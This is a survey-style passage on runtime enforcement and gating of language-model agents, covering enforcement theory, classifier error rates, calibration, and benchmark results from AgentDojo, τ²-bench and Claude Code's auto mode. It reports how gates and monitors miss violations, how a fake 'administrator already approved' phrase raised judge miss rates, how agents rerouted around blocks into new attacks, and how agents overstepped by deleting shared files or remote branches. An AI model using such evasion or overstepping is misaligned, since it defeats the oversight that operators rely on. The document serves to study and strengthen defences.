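The general construction can also be a poor guide to design. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found that the edit automata a designer can write differ from those the enforcement theorems construct. The theorems' construction outputs the longest valid prefix of an invalid run, so one transaction that can't be corrected would permanently stop the program's output. Most designers would rather drop that transaction and let the next one through.

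### What irreversibility takes away

Holding actions works only if the program can continue while they wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails when an action needs an outside system. An enforcer cannot hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. They note that holding can also fail because a delay changes an action's effect, or because the enforcer lacks the secret key it needs to insert the action.

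The first of these is a problem for the office assistant's payments. In the formal model, the enforcer holds "pay" until "confirm" arrives. In the office, the bank cannot confirm a payment it has not received, so the enforcer and the bank would wait for each other indefinitely. The enforcer also cannot forge the bank's "confirm". Holding works only when the awaited event does not depend on the held action, as with a manager's approval or an entry that the assistant must later write in the accounts.

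An enforcer can have more control over some actions than others. Basin and colleagues distinguished actions an enforcer can control from actions it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) generalises this distinction to a lattice, which orders actions by how much control the enforcer has over them.

Ray studies the case in which the enforcer has no power to hold anything. The gate bases each decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposal, and the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Ray's first theorem says what such a gate can do. For any policy that permits at least one run, a sound and transparent gate exists exactly when

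- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's bookkeeping can recognise the good prefixes, meaning the prefixes that are not yet bad.

The theorem's bookkeeping consists of a finite set of states, some stored values and some counters. That is enough to enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, with the gate keeping a running total per recipient per day and relying on a trusted clock. If the gate may run any program, the condition becomes that some program can decide whether a prefix is good. The theorem assumes that the answers to the gate's questions are correct, and Ray handles fallible judges separately with statistical methods.

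One direction of the proof is the construction already used for the email rule. The other direction shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose some gate is sound and transparent for a property that is not a safety property. Then some run $x$ violates the property but has no bad prefix. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of $x$ to the gate one at a time.

1. At step $t$, the first $t$ actions of $x$ do not form a bad prefix, so some compliant run $z$ begins with exactly those actions.
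2. If the program were producing $z$, transparency would oblige the gate to allow action $t$.
3. The history and the proposal are identical in the two cases, so a deterministic gate gives the same answer and allows action $t$ of $x$ too.
4. This holds for every $t$. The gate therefore allows the whole of $x$, which violates the property, so it was not sound after all.

A gate cannot tell a run that will recover from one that won't until it is too late to prevent the violation. Ray's first proposition applies this to the rule that a confirm follows every payment. In the run "pay, read, read, read, ...", the gate has to allow the payment, because "pay, confirm" would comply. Once the payment has gone out, blocking the reads cannot bring the money back. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment, at least in the formal model, where the confirm still arrives while the payment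 is held. Gates therefore enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata.

Ray's definition of soundness, as written, is slightly too weak for this proof. It requires only that no bad prefix take effect, and the payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound. The proof works if soundness instead requires that the run that takes effect satisfy the property.

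Ray also rules out some ways around the result. Replacing the payment with a different action changes a compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment recreates the original problem. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either. Transparency would require the gate to allow each step of $x$ with probability one, and since there are countably many steps, it would then allow all of them with probability one.

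An irreversible action can still be delayed, as when an email waits in an outbox. Ray writes that irreversibility removes the power to delay an action and release it later, but this confuses two restrictions. Irreversibility removes the option of acting first and undoing the action if confirmation doesn't arrive, while the demand for an immediate answer removes the option of waiting. A gate that must answer immediately on irreversible actions has neither option. A company that can relax that demand, for example by staging actions in a queue, can regain some ability to wait without making any action reversible.

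The requirement that the gate recognise good prefixes is less of an obstacle, since any working gate already meets it. One can test a finite sequence of actions by submitting them to the gate in order. If the gate allows every action, the sequence is a good prefix.

Checking whether a rule forbids anything can be harder than enforcing it. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and compared with zero, no program can determine for every rule whether it forbids anything. A gate could still enforce such a rule step by step, but the person who wrote the rule could not rely on an automatic check to discover that it never blocks an action. Ray shows that the check is possible for a more restricted language, which covers spending caps, quotas and bans on sending after access has ended.

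### Actions whose results the agent needs

An action can be impossible to hold back even when it is reversible. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) covers a feature of real programs that edit automata leave out: actions return results. In its example, the program `x = input(); output(x)` requests input and then prints it. An enforcer that holds the input request until it has seen what the program prints will wait forever, because the program has nothing to print until it receives the input.

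Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, observes that in many real systems the program cannot continue until the action returns its result. Language-model agents often work this way. The office assistant reads an invoice to find out how much to pay. If an enforcer holds the read until it knows which payment will follow, the assistant never learns the amount and so never proposes a payment. The enforcer could return an invented invoice so that the assistant can continue, but the payment it then judged would be based on a false amount. If the enforcer instead reports that a payment succeeded while still holding it in memory, the assistant might write to the supplier that the money is on its way.

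Ligatti and Reddy replace edit automata with *mandatory results automata*, which sit between the program and the system and receive actions from the first and results from the second. After receiving an action or a result, the automaton must output an action or a result before it receives anything else. It can do more than halt the program, but it is weaker than an edit automaton, which can in effect look arbitrarily far into the future by postponing its decision. Ligatti and Reddy consider such postponement unrealistic in normal conditions.

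The enforcer can still delay an action briefly, as long as it isn't waiting for the program to do something else. In one of their examples, a program asks to shut down the computer, and the automaton shows the user a confirmation box. If the user clicks OK, the automaton carries out the shutdown. If the user cancels, it returns an empty result to the program. The program waits throughout, just as an assistant can wait while a manager approves a deletion. Mandatory results therefore let an enforcer ask someone else before allowing an action, but not hold the action until the agent's own later behaviour shows whether it was acceptable.

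Reddy shows that enforcers in this model can guarantee every safety policy and some nontrivial liveness policies. This is consistent with Ray's theorem because a mandatory results automaton can take actions of its own, whereas Ray's gate can only give one answer to each proposal. If the requirement is that a log entry eventually follows every payment, an enforcer with access to the log can write the entry itself, but it cannot produce the bank's confirm.

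A model between the two extremes may be possible, since some of an agent's actions don't need an immediate result. Ligatti and Reddy raise this possibility but note that the enforcer would have to know when the program is waiting for a result and which action that result belongs to. They suggest analysing the program's code in advance to find out, and warn that this could get complicated. An agent whose next step comes from a language model would presumably be harder to analyse than an ordinary program.

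An enforcer that controls results can also prevent some harms after an action has run. In another example from Ligatti and Reddy, an untrusted program requests a list of the files in a folder. The automaton allows the request, removes the names of hidden files from the resulting list and passes on the rest. This prevents the harm, which would have come from the program receiving the hidden names. Filtering the result can't prevent a harmful payment, because the money has left the account whether or not the enforcer passes on the receipt.

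## Agent behaviour that shows itself as wrong only after execution

With real agents, a gate often doesn't control the last step of a violation, or doesn't have the facts that make that step a violation. The table lists six kinds of behaviour that can get past a gate, each with an example from the office assistant.

| Behaviour | What the log shows afterwards | What the gate lacked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
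| Deleting a "temporary" folder that also holds shared results | The shared results are gone | The current contents of the folder |
| Paying an invoice without checking that the goods arrived | A payment with no check before it | A rule requiring the check |
| Making small payments that together exceed the budget | A total above the budget | The running total |
| Writing an email whose wording depends on the salary file | An ordinary email | What the assistant would have written if the salaries had been different |
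| Never filing the tax return | A missed deadline | A proposed action to block |
| Acting through a route that has no check | An effect with no matching gate decision | The proposal itself |

### Hazards in the environment

Suppose an agent has to delete some temporary files. Its notes from an earlier session describe a folder as disposable, but someone may since have turned that folder into a link to shared results. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses this example to show that an agent can have both permission and a plausible reason for a harmful action. The delete command is identical in the harmless and harmful cases, so a gate that examines only the command and the agent's earlier actions cannot tell them apart. A monitor that compares the disk before and after the deletion will find the shared results missing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls an action a *silent failure* if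 it takes effect but produces a different result from the intended one.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, measured how often such hazards lead an agent to act unsafely. They took 40 ordinary desktop tasks and created 45 hazardous versions by changing the computer's files or settings but not the user's instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Every hazardous version still had a safe solution, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete all the original versions. It completed 28 of the 45 hazardous versions safely. In the other 17, it did what the user had asked but violated at least one of the added safety conditions, for example by deleting something it should have kept.

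Adding a gate barely helped. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each proposed action using the user's instruction, a screenshot and a structured description of the interface. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but even a perfect reviewer can't account for a file that its input doesn't show.

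One remedy is to give the gate more facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look valid but break company policy because of facts missing from the agent's context. An enforcement system with access to a model of those facts reached 93.0 percent accuracy on the paper's benchmark. Wu and Gong present this as what is achievable under favourable conditions.

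If nobody has recorded the relevant fact, the gate can follow a stricter rule, under which an action may proceed only if it would be safe in every situation that the evidence leaves plausible. Akewar and Ranjan's version gives a probability bound. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the list of candidate situations omits the true one, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that the system wrongly discards the true situation when it is on the list. Then

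$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action}) \le \alpha + \beta.$$

In a simulator, an agent that acted on the single most plausible situation did something unsafe in 41.2 percent of episodes. The strict rule, with $\alpha$ set at 5 percent, cut this to 2.5 percent, but the agent declined to act in 52.8 percent of episodes. When the agent could first make up to two harmless lookups, such as checking who owns a folder, it never had to decline, and the rate of unsafe actions was 2.6 percent.

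The drawbacks of the stricter rule depend heavily on whether the gate can look up what it needs. The simulator made this easy because each episode had three to six candidate situations and lookups always gave the right answer. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the list in about 10 percent of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent.

A lookup can also go out of date. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the examples of a permission revoked after the check and a file changed after a scan. It recommends rechecking the conditions immediately before each sensitive effect.

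### Actions without enough evidence

An action can also be wrong because the agent had no good reason to take it. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, there is usually no rule against editing a particular function. But if the agent hasn't looked at the code that calls the function, the edit is a guess. The log shows that the agent skipped this step, but unless someone has written down what the task required, a monitor or gate has nothing to compare the log with.

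*From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines the missing requirement for a set of test cases. If $R(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ depends on, then

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \forall r \in R(a):\; r \text{ is established before } a.$$

The best of the ten combinations of model and agent software tested there handled 67.2 percent of cases fully correctly. Some of the remaining cases may have failed for reasons other than unsupported actions, such as using the wrong tool.

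Once someone has specified $R(a)$, the requirement is an ordinary safety property, because a run becomes a bad prefix as soon as the agent takes an unsupported action. The difficulty is writing the list for each new task. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) describe ECLoop, a system that writes the list automatically for coding agents. They use the term *premature commitment* for an edit or submission made before the agent has examined the relevant evidence.

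ECLoop works as follows.

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists what the agent should examine before each type of edit or submission.
2. Ordinary software ties each item to specific functions or files and drops any item it cannot tie down. Some items have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then is it clear whose callers matter.
3. The agent can read, search and run diagnostics freely. ECLoop checks the log of these steps against the list using fixed rules, without asking a model, and tells the agent what is still missing.
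4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, ECLoop holds it back if any item relevant to that action is missing. After three holds on the same target it lets the action through and records what was missing.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests. They used two models, each with two programs that run the model and execute its commands.

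| Model and program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The stricter rule interfered little with legitimate work here. With ECLoop, agents failed to solve between 9 and 16 bugs that they had solved without it, and they used 1.4 to 12.1 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Checking afterwards did worse, as the share of solved bugs fell by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5 when the model reviewed and revised its finished patch up to three times. This is weak evidence against monitors in general, because a model reviewing its own work may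 repeat its mistakes.

ECLoop also worked better when it blocked actions than when it only gave advice. On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop still listed the missing evidence but blocked nothing.

ECLoop's three-hold limit suits code, because a developer can discard a bad patch. Xu and colleagues attribute the few newly failed bugs to this limit, which eventually let poorly supported edits through. For an irreversible action, such as a large payment, a company would probably want the fourth attempt to go to a person. ECLoop also checks only that the agent opened the relevant code, which it may still misunderstand. The same model writes the list and does the repair, so it may overlook the same thing in both.

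### Permitted steps that add up to harm

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes *local* violations, which are evident from the proposed action itself, from *cumulative* ones, which are evident only when the action is considered together with earlier events. For example, a payment to a banned recipient is a local violation, while going over budget is usually a cumulative one.

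Suppose the office assistant may make payments of up to €500 each and no more than €1,000 a day, and it proposes three payments of €400 in one day. A gate that checks only the amount of each payment allows all three, and a monitor that adds up the log detects the €1,200 total only after the third has gone out. A gate that keeps a running total blocks the third payment because it would exceed the daily cap. This prevents every breach of the cap without blocking legitimate work, provided the gate keeps its total for the whole day. If the total resets whenever the assistant starts a new session, the daily cap becomes a cap per session.

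It is harder when the cost is unknown until the action has finished, as with calls to a language model, whose price depends on how much text the model produces. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending, drawn from 21 software frameworks. If a program checks its spending after each call, it discovers the excess once it already owes the money. Khan's alternative is to reserve a cautious estimate of the cost before the call and return the unused part afterwards. A call may proceed only if

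$$\text{spent} + \text{reserved} + \text{estimated maximum cost} \le \text{cap}.$$

Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call, which leaves money idle and can make a program refuse a call that it could easily have afforded. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. With some reasoning models, the caller also pays for hidden text that the output limit doesn't cover, so the estimate can be too low. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls in that case.

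Running copies of the assistant in parallel can also cause overspending. Two copies might both read a total of €800 and each pay €200 before either updates the total. In Khan's experiment, copies sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs, but in none when a lock let only one copy use the counter at a time.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar reservation system and adds a rule that the system charges the full reserved amount if nobody can establish what a call used. The system also keeps unresolved reservations on record, since an accounting failure after an external effect cannot undo the effect.

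The gate can track money by keeping a total, because amounts simply add up. For data, it has to track which documents the agent derived from which, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* includes a third verdict, "unknown", for when that record is incomplete. A company will stop some harmless work if it blocks every unknown case and miss some violations if it allows them.

### Information flow

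As Schneider argues, we cannot determine whether the assistant's emails reveal anything about the salary file by testing each run on its own.

Suppose the file holds a salary of either 40 or 60 thousand, and the assistant emails a stranger either "yes" or "no". If both answers can occur with both salaries, a stranger who receives "yes" cannot tell which salary is in the file. If someone then changes the assistant so that it always answers "yes" when the salary is 40 and "no" when it is 60, the answer reveals the salary. But the two remaining runs, "40, yes" and "60, no", were already possible before the change. A test that checks each run on its own must accept both runs in the first case, so it must also accept them in the second.

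If every run in a set has some property, so does every run in any subset. But a set of runs can preserve secrecy when a subset of it does not, because removing runs can create a link between the secret and the message.

Here the monitor cannot detect a leak any better than the gate can. Its log contains a file read and an email saying "yes" whether or not the assistant leaks. An auditor could instead run several copies of the assistant with different salaries in the file and compare the emails. That could reveal a leak, but it requires many runs.

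A gate can still enforce the stricter ban on sending anything after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless emails, such as an answer to a supplier's question about that supplier's own invoice. With sensitivity labels on individual files, as in Tether, the gate blocks fewer harmless emails, though it still blocks some.

### Duties left undone

If the assistant never files the company's tax return, a monitor that tracks due dates can report the missed deadline, but a gate has nothing to block because the assistant never proposed a filing.

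In Schneider's example, a business takes a customer's money. A gate can enforce the rule that after a payment the business does nothing except serve that customer. This rule is stricter than most businesses would want, since all other work has to wait, and it still doesn't guarantee service, because the business can comply by doing nothing. A gate can't enforce the requirement that service follows payment, for the same reason it can't enforce the rule that a confirm follows every payment.

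A gate can even cause an omission. If it holds a tax payment until a manager approves it and the manager is on holiday, the company misses the deadline.

Monitoring is often the better tool here, because a warning a week before the deadline gives an employee time to file the return. Some software can also perform the duty itself, for instance by submitting a prepared return on the last day.

### Actions that never reach the gate

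The discussion so far has assumed that the gate can examine whatever the agent proposes. That requires complete mediation, which is hard to achieve because an agent's decisions can take effect by several routes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) identifies 15 such routes, called action paths, and eight arrangements of controls found in practice. One arrangement has no controls. The others place them in front of the agent's tools, inside the agent's software, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network.

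In an initial analysis on paper, the simplest gateway in front of the tools checks one of the 15 paths, and the most thorough checks three. The agent software's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Five paths go unchecked in every arrangement outside the kernel, so combining those arrangements would not cover them. Whether some other paths are checked depends on the details of the installation.

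Toyoda and colleagues then tested real products by replaying a fixed set of 15 actions. These covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis on paper remains untested. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened, and they compared its record with each product's own log. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel-level product checked seven actions and stopped one of them. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel control checks only the operations that its designers have connected it to.

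Together, the two set-ups checked 14 of the 15 actions, and Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different levels. But a control in the kernel can identify only that a program opened a certain file, not which tool call or conversation led to it. A rule such as "only open invoices from the supplier the user asked about" would be very hard to enforce there. The counts also measure only whether a control examined an action, not whether it made the right decision.

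A company can prevent some violations without examining each action. In one test setup, a default ban on direct network connections stopped both direct connections. Such a ban also stops legitimate connections until someone adds an exception.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

A gate that checks every action and classifies most of them correctly may still leave the user's task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Its main evidence is a system that blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

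Both numbers come from one experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which gave two small open-weight models simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one version, a verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules and explained any rejection so that the agent could revise its proposal. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of the episodes with a verifier. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed correctly without breaking a rule.

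| Model and setting | Without a verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The 94 percent applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the verifier rejected 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke a rule. The model completed no tasks safely there even without a verifier, so blocking cannot have caused the low rate of safe completion. Safe success did not fall in any of the four comparisons, although Dantas and colleagues state in one table that enforcement reduced it. The experiment supports the more modest claim that blocking most violations did little to help these models finish their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low", partly because nobody has replicated it. Larger models might recover from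 a rejection much more often.

In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's desktop experiment, which used a stronger agent, the gate did not increase the number of safe completions either. The theory gives a reason to expect this. Finishing the task is a liveness requirement, and a gate can enforce only safety properties.

The agent's ability to recover after a refusal therefore matters a great deal. Sah and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after an intervention in about 21 percent of cases in the simpler airline tasks, but almost never recovered from safety rejections in the shop. Most of its violations in the shop involved made-up customer or order identifiers, so to comply it had to get the real ones from the customer or the shop's records. The coding agents in the ECLoop study also had to stop and find information, but they could usually get it by reading another file.

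## Checks that can be wrong, and when checking afterwards costs less

Ray's theorem on gates assumes that every check a gate runs gives the correct answer. A program can check how much a recipient has received today by looking up the total. Checking whether an email contains personal data is harder. A search pattern will find a phone number, but it won't find "the woman above the bakery who has missed three payments". Catching that requires judging what the email means, and in practice this is usually done by a second language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

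The case for prevention is weaker when the check can be wrong. Even if the check runs before an assistant's email goes out, its errors let some violations through and block some legitimate work. Depending on how much harm those errors do, a company might do better to let the assistant act and repair the mistakes afterwards.

### Misses and false blocks

A *miss* is a violating action that the gate lets through, and a *false block* is a compliant action that it stops. Suppose the judge gives each proposed email a risk score $s$, and the gate blocks the email if the score is at least some threshold $\theta$. In Ray's definitions, the miss rate $\beta$ and the false-block rate $\alpha$ are

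$$\beta(\theta)=\Pr(s<\theta \mid \text{violating}),\qquad \alpha(\theta)=\Pr(s\ge\theta \mid \text{compliant}).$$

The miss rate is the share of violating emails that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant emails that it blocks. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is high. If one email in 1,000 violates the rule, a gate that blocks nothing makes the right decision 99.9 percent of the time but has a miss rate of 100 percent.

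Raising the threshold puts more scores below it, so the miss rate rises or stays the same and the false-block rate falls or stays the same. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Both rates can be zero only if every violating email scores higher than every compliant one, which rarely happens with real judges. The table gives an invented example with 10 emails that contain personal data and 100 that don't.

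| Block at a score of | Violating emails missed | Miss rate | Compliant emails blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 6 of 10 | 60% | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 50 or more | 3 of 10 | 30% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| 20 or more | 1 of 10 | 10% | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| 0 or more | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 blocks two more leaks and 20 more ordinary emails. At a threshold of 0, the gate prevents every leak because it blocks all email.

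The AI company Anthropic faces the same choice with its widely used coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for many users. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier examines each tool call so that the agent doesn't have to ask the user for permission. Anthropic built it partly in response to incidents in which a model overstepped, for example by deleting remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction.

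The classifier works in stages, and the blog gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's error rates. The first stage alone falsely blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6 percent of real overeager actions. The full pipeline cut false blocks to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions to test on, so the miss rates are rough.

Error rates also depend on which cases are tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of the same gate on 128 scenarios that differed in how precisely the user had specified the task and how much damage the agent could do. The gate missed 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. A company that relied on the 17 percent figure for work like this would badly underestimate how many harmful actions the gate misses.

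### The best possible trade-off

Ray uses a classical statistical result by Neyman and Pearson to show how far a company can lower its error rates by applying a cleverer rule to the same scores or by combining several judges. The best possible gate ranks everything the judge might observe by the ratio of its probability among violating actions to its probability among compliant ones. It blocks the observations with the highest ratios first, and stops once it reaches its target miss rate.

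In the invented example, 40 percent of violating emails and 1 percent of compliant ones score 80 or more, so the ratio there is 40. It is 7.5 for scores from 50 to 79, 1 for scores from 20 to 49, and about 0.13 below that. To reach a miss rate of 20 percent, the gate should block every email that scores 50 or more and block half of those between 20 and 49 at random. That gives a false-block rate of 15 percent, and no other rule based on these four bands gives a lower one at the same miss rate.

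Ray writes $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ for the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with information $I$ and a miss rate of at most $\beta$. Plotted against $\beta$, it forms a frontier, and combining judges can't get below it unless they bring in new information. If $I'$ contains everything in $I$ and more, then

$$\text{roc}_{I'}(\beta)\le \text{roc}_{I}(\beta)\quad\text{for every } \beta.$$

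For example, a judge that sees the recipient can distinguish a payslip being sent to the employee from the same payslip being sent to a stranger. But the inequality describes the best possible use of the information, and an actual model may use it poorly.

Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair, and the instructions behind them, were identical except that one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than guess. With the context added, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1 percent, and one with half a billion scored 50 percent.

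Even a low miss rate becomes a problem over a long run. If an agent makes $H$ violating attempts and each has an independent chance $\beta$ of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

With a 5 percent miss rate and 20 attempts, that is 64 percent.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Nobody knows the exact distribution of scores in advance, so a company has to choose its threshold from examples. Ray adapts conformal risk control, an existing statistical method that keeps the expected miss rate at or below a target $\delta$ whatever the distribution. For a single decision, the method works as follows.

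1. Collect $n$ examples of violating actions and have the judge score them.
2. Calculate $k=\lfloor (n+1)\delta\rfloor$, which means rounding $(n+1)\delta$ down to a whole number.
3. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. If $k$ is 0, block everything.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it scores below the $k$-th lowest example, which happens with probability at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta$.

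With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With 17 examples, $(17+1)\times 0.05$ is 0.9, so $k$ is 0 and the gate blocks everything. The guarantee then holds only trivially, because a gate that blocks everything misses nothing. A 5 percent target needs at least 19 examples. For a run with up to 20 decisions, the basic method divides the target by 20, so the company needs at least 399 examples. It can avoid the division by calibrating on whole runs, if it has a collection of runs that resemble future ones.

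Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The set contained 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Calibrating on half of the instructions left too few attacks for a target of missing at most 5 percent, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10 percent target, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0 percent of attacks but also blocked 78.0 percent of ordinary tasks. At 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent of attacks, but the statistical upper bound was 26.4 percent, so there was too little data to confirm that it met the target. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding context, which probably made their job harder.

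The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling the examples, which an attacker has reason to prevent. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, miss rates at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. The other three showed no clear change.

### When a block changes the next proposal

Once a gate is running, the assistant responds to it. If it is refused permission to email a customer's details, it might give up, or it might put the same details in a calendar invitation. A company may therefore misjudge the gate's value if it only counts how many violations the gate would have stopped in logs from an assistant running without one.

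Ray proves that no one can determine from the old logs which of these will happen. Take two assistants that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, the first always proposes something harmless, while the second sometimes proposes a fresh violation. If the judge is uninformative, a gate that keeps both entirely safe has to block the first proposal from each assistant and also the second assistant's next proposal. The second assistant therefore loses more legitimate work. Their ungated logs are the same, so someone has to run the assistants with the gate on to find the difference.

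Ray did this with a small open model as the agent, using 949 AgentDojo episodes under each condition.

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls, whether or not they were harmful. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the judge blocked 85 percent of calls and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The larger judge blocked far fewer calls, and its overall effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

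A rerun of 389 episodes compared the same task and attack with and without a gate. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call sometimes led the agent into a different attack. But some of these cases may be variation between runs, because the ungated agent fell for 45 attacks in these episodes in the first run and 38 in the second.

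### Gates that read the records

Many rules can be checked without judging meaning. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four gates written as ordinary short programs. The agent worked for a simulated airline in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without the gates, 78 percent of the observed failures left the database wrong and produced no error message.

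Before the agent changes a booking, each gate reads the database and checks one rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation or whether the number of passengers would change. If the change would break the rule, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs per condition. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the model solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in an experiment that was not repeated.

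The gate improved results here, whereas the small customer-service models in *The Verifier Tax* gained almost nothing from a verifier. The benchmark's scoring may explain the improvement. It scores the final state of the database, and one forbidden change is enough to fail a task. When a customer lies to get a refund, the agent may only need to leave the booking alone to succeed. In one such task, agents with the gate succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

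A fixed program always returns the same result for the same input, but its author may have written the rule incorrectly. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, compared with 2 of the baggage gate's 42. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

Unlike the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation, and a gate misses 10 percent of violations and blocks 2 percent of compliant actions. Per 1,000 actions, it blocks on average 0.9 violations and about 20 compliant actions, so only 4 percent of its blocks are correct. An employee who reviews those blocks may soon stop taking them seriously.

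The gates also failed in other ways. In one task the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts, and with GPT-5.2 the agent did worse than before on three tasks where gates fired. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a coding error that blocked corrected retries. They wrote and tested the gates on the same airline tasks, so the gates may perform worse on new tasks.

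If a gate crashes, their system lets the call through. That avoids false blocks and may be the right choice for a booking that an employee can restore. A company would probably want a crashed gate to block an irreversible payment.

### Combining records with a judge

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) combines both kinds of check in a system called JevAct. A language model first turns a written policy into short programs and yes/no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the programs check dates, amounts and other facts in the records. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, and gives a probability for each answer. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5 percent or less. If the proposal fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the proposal.

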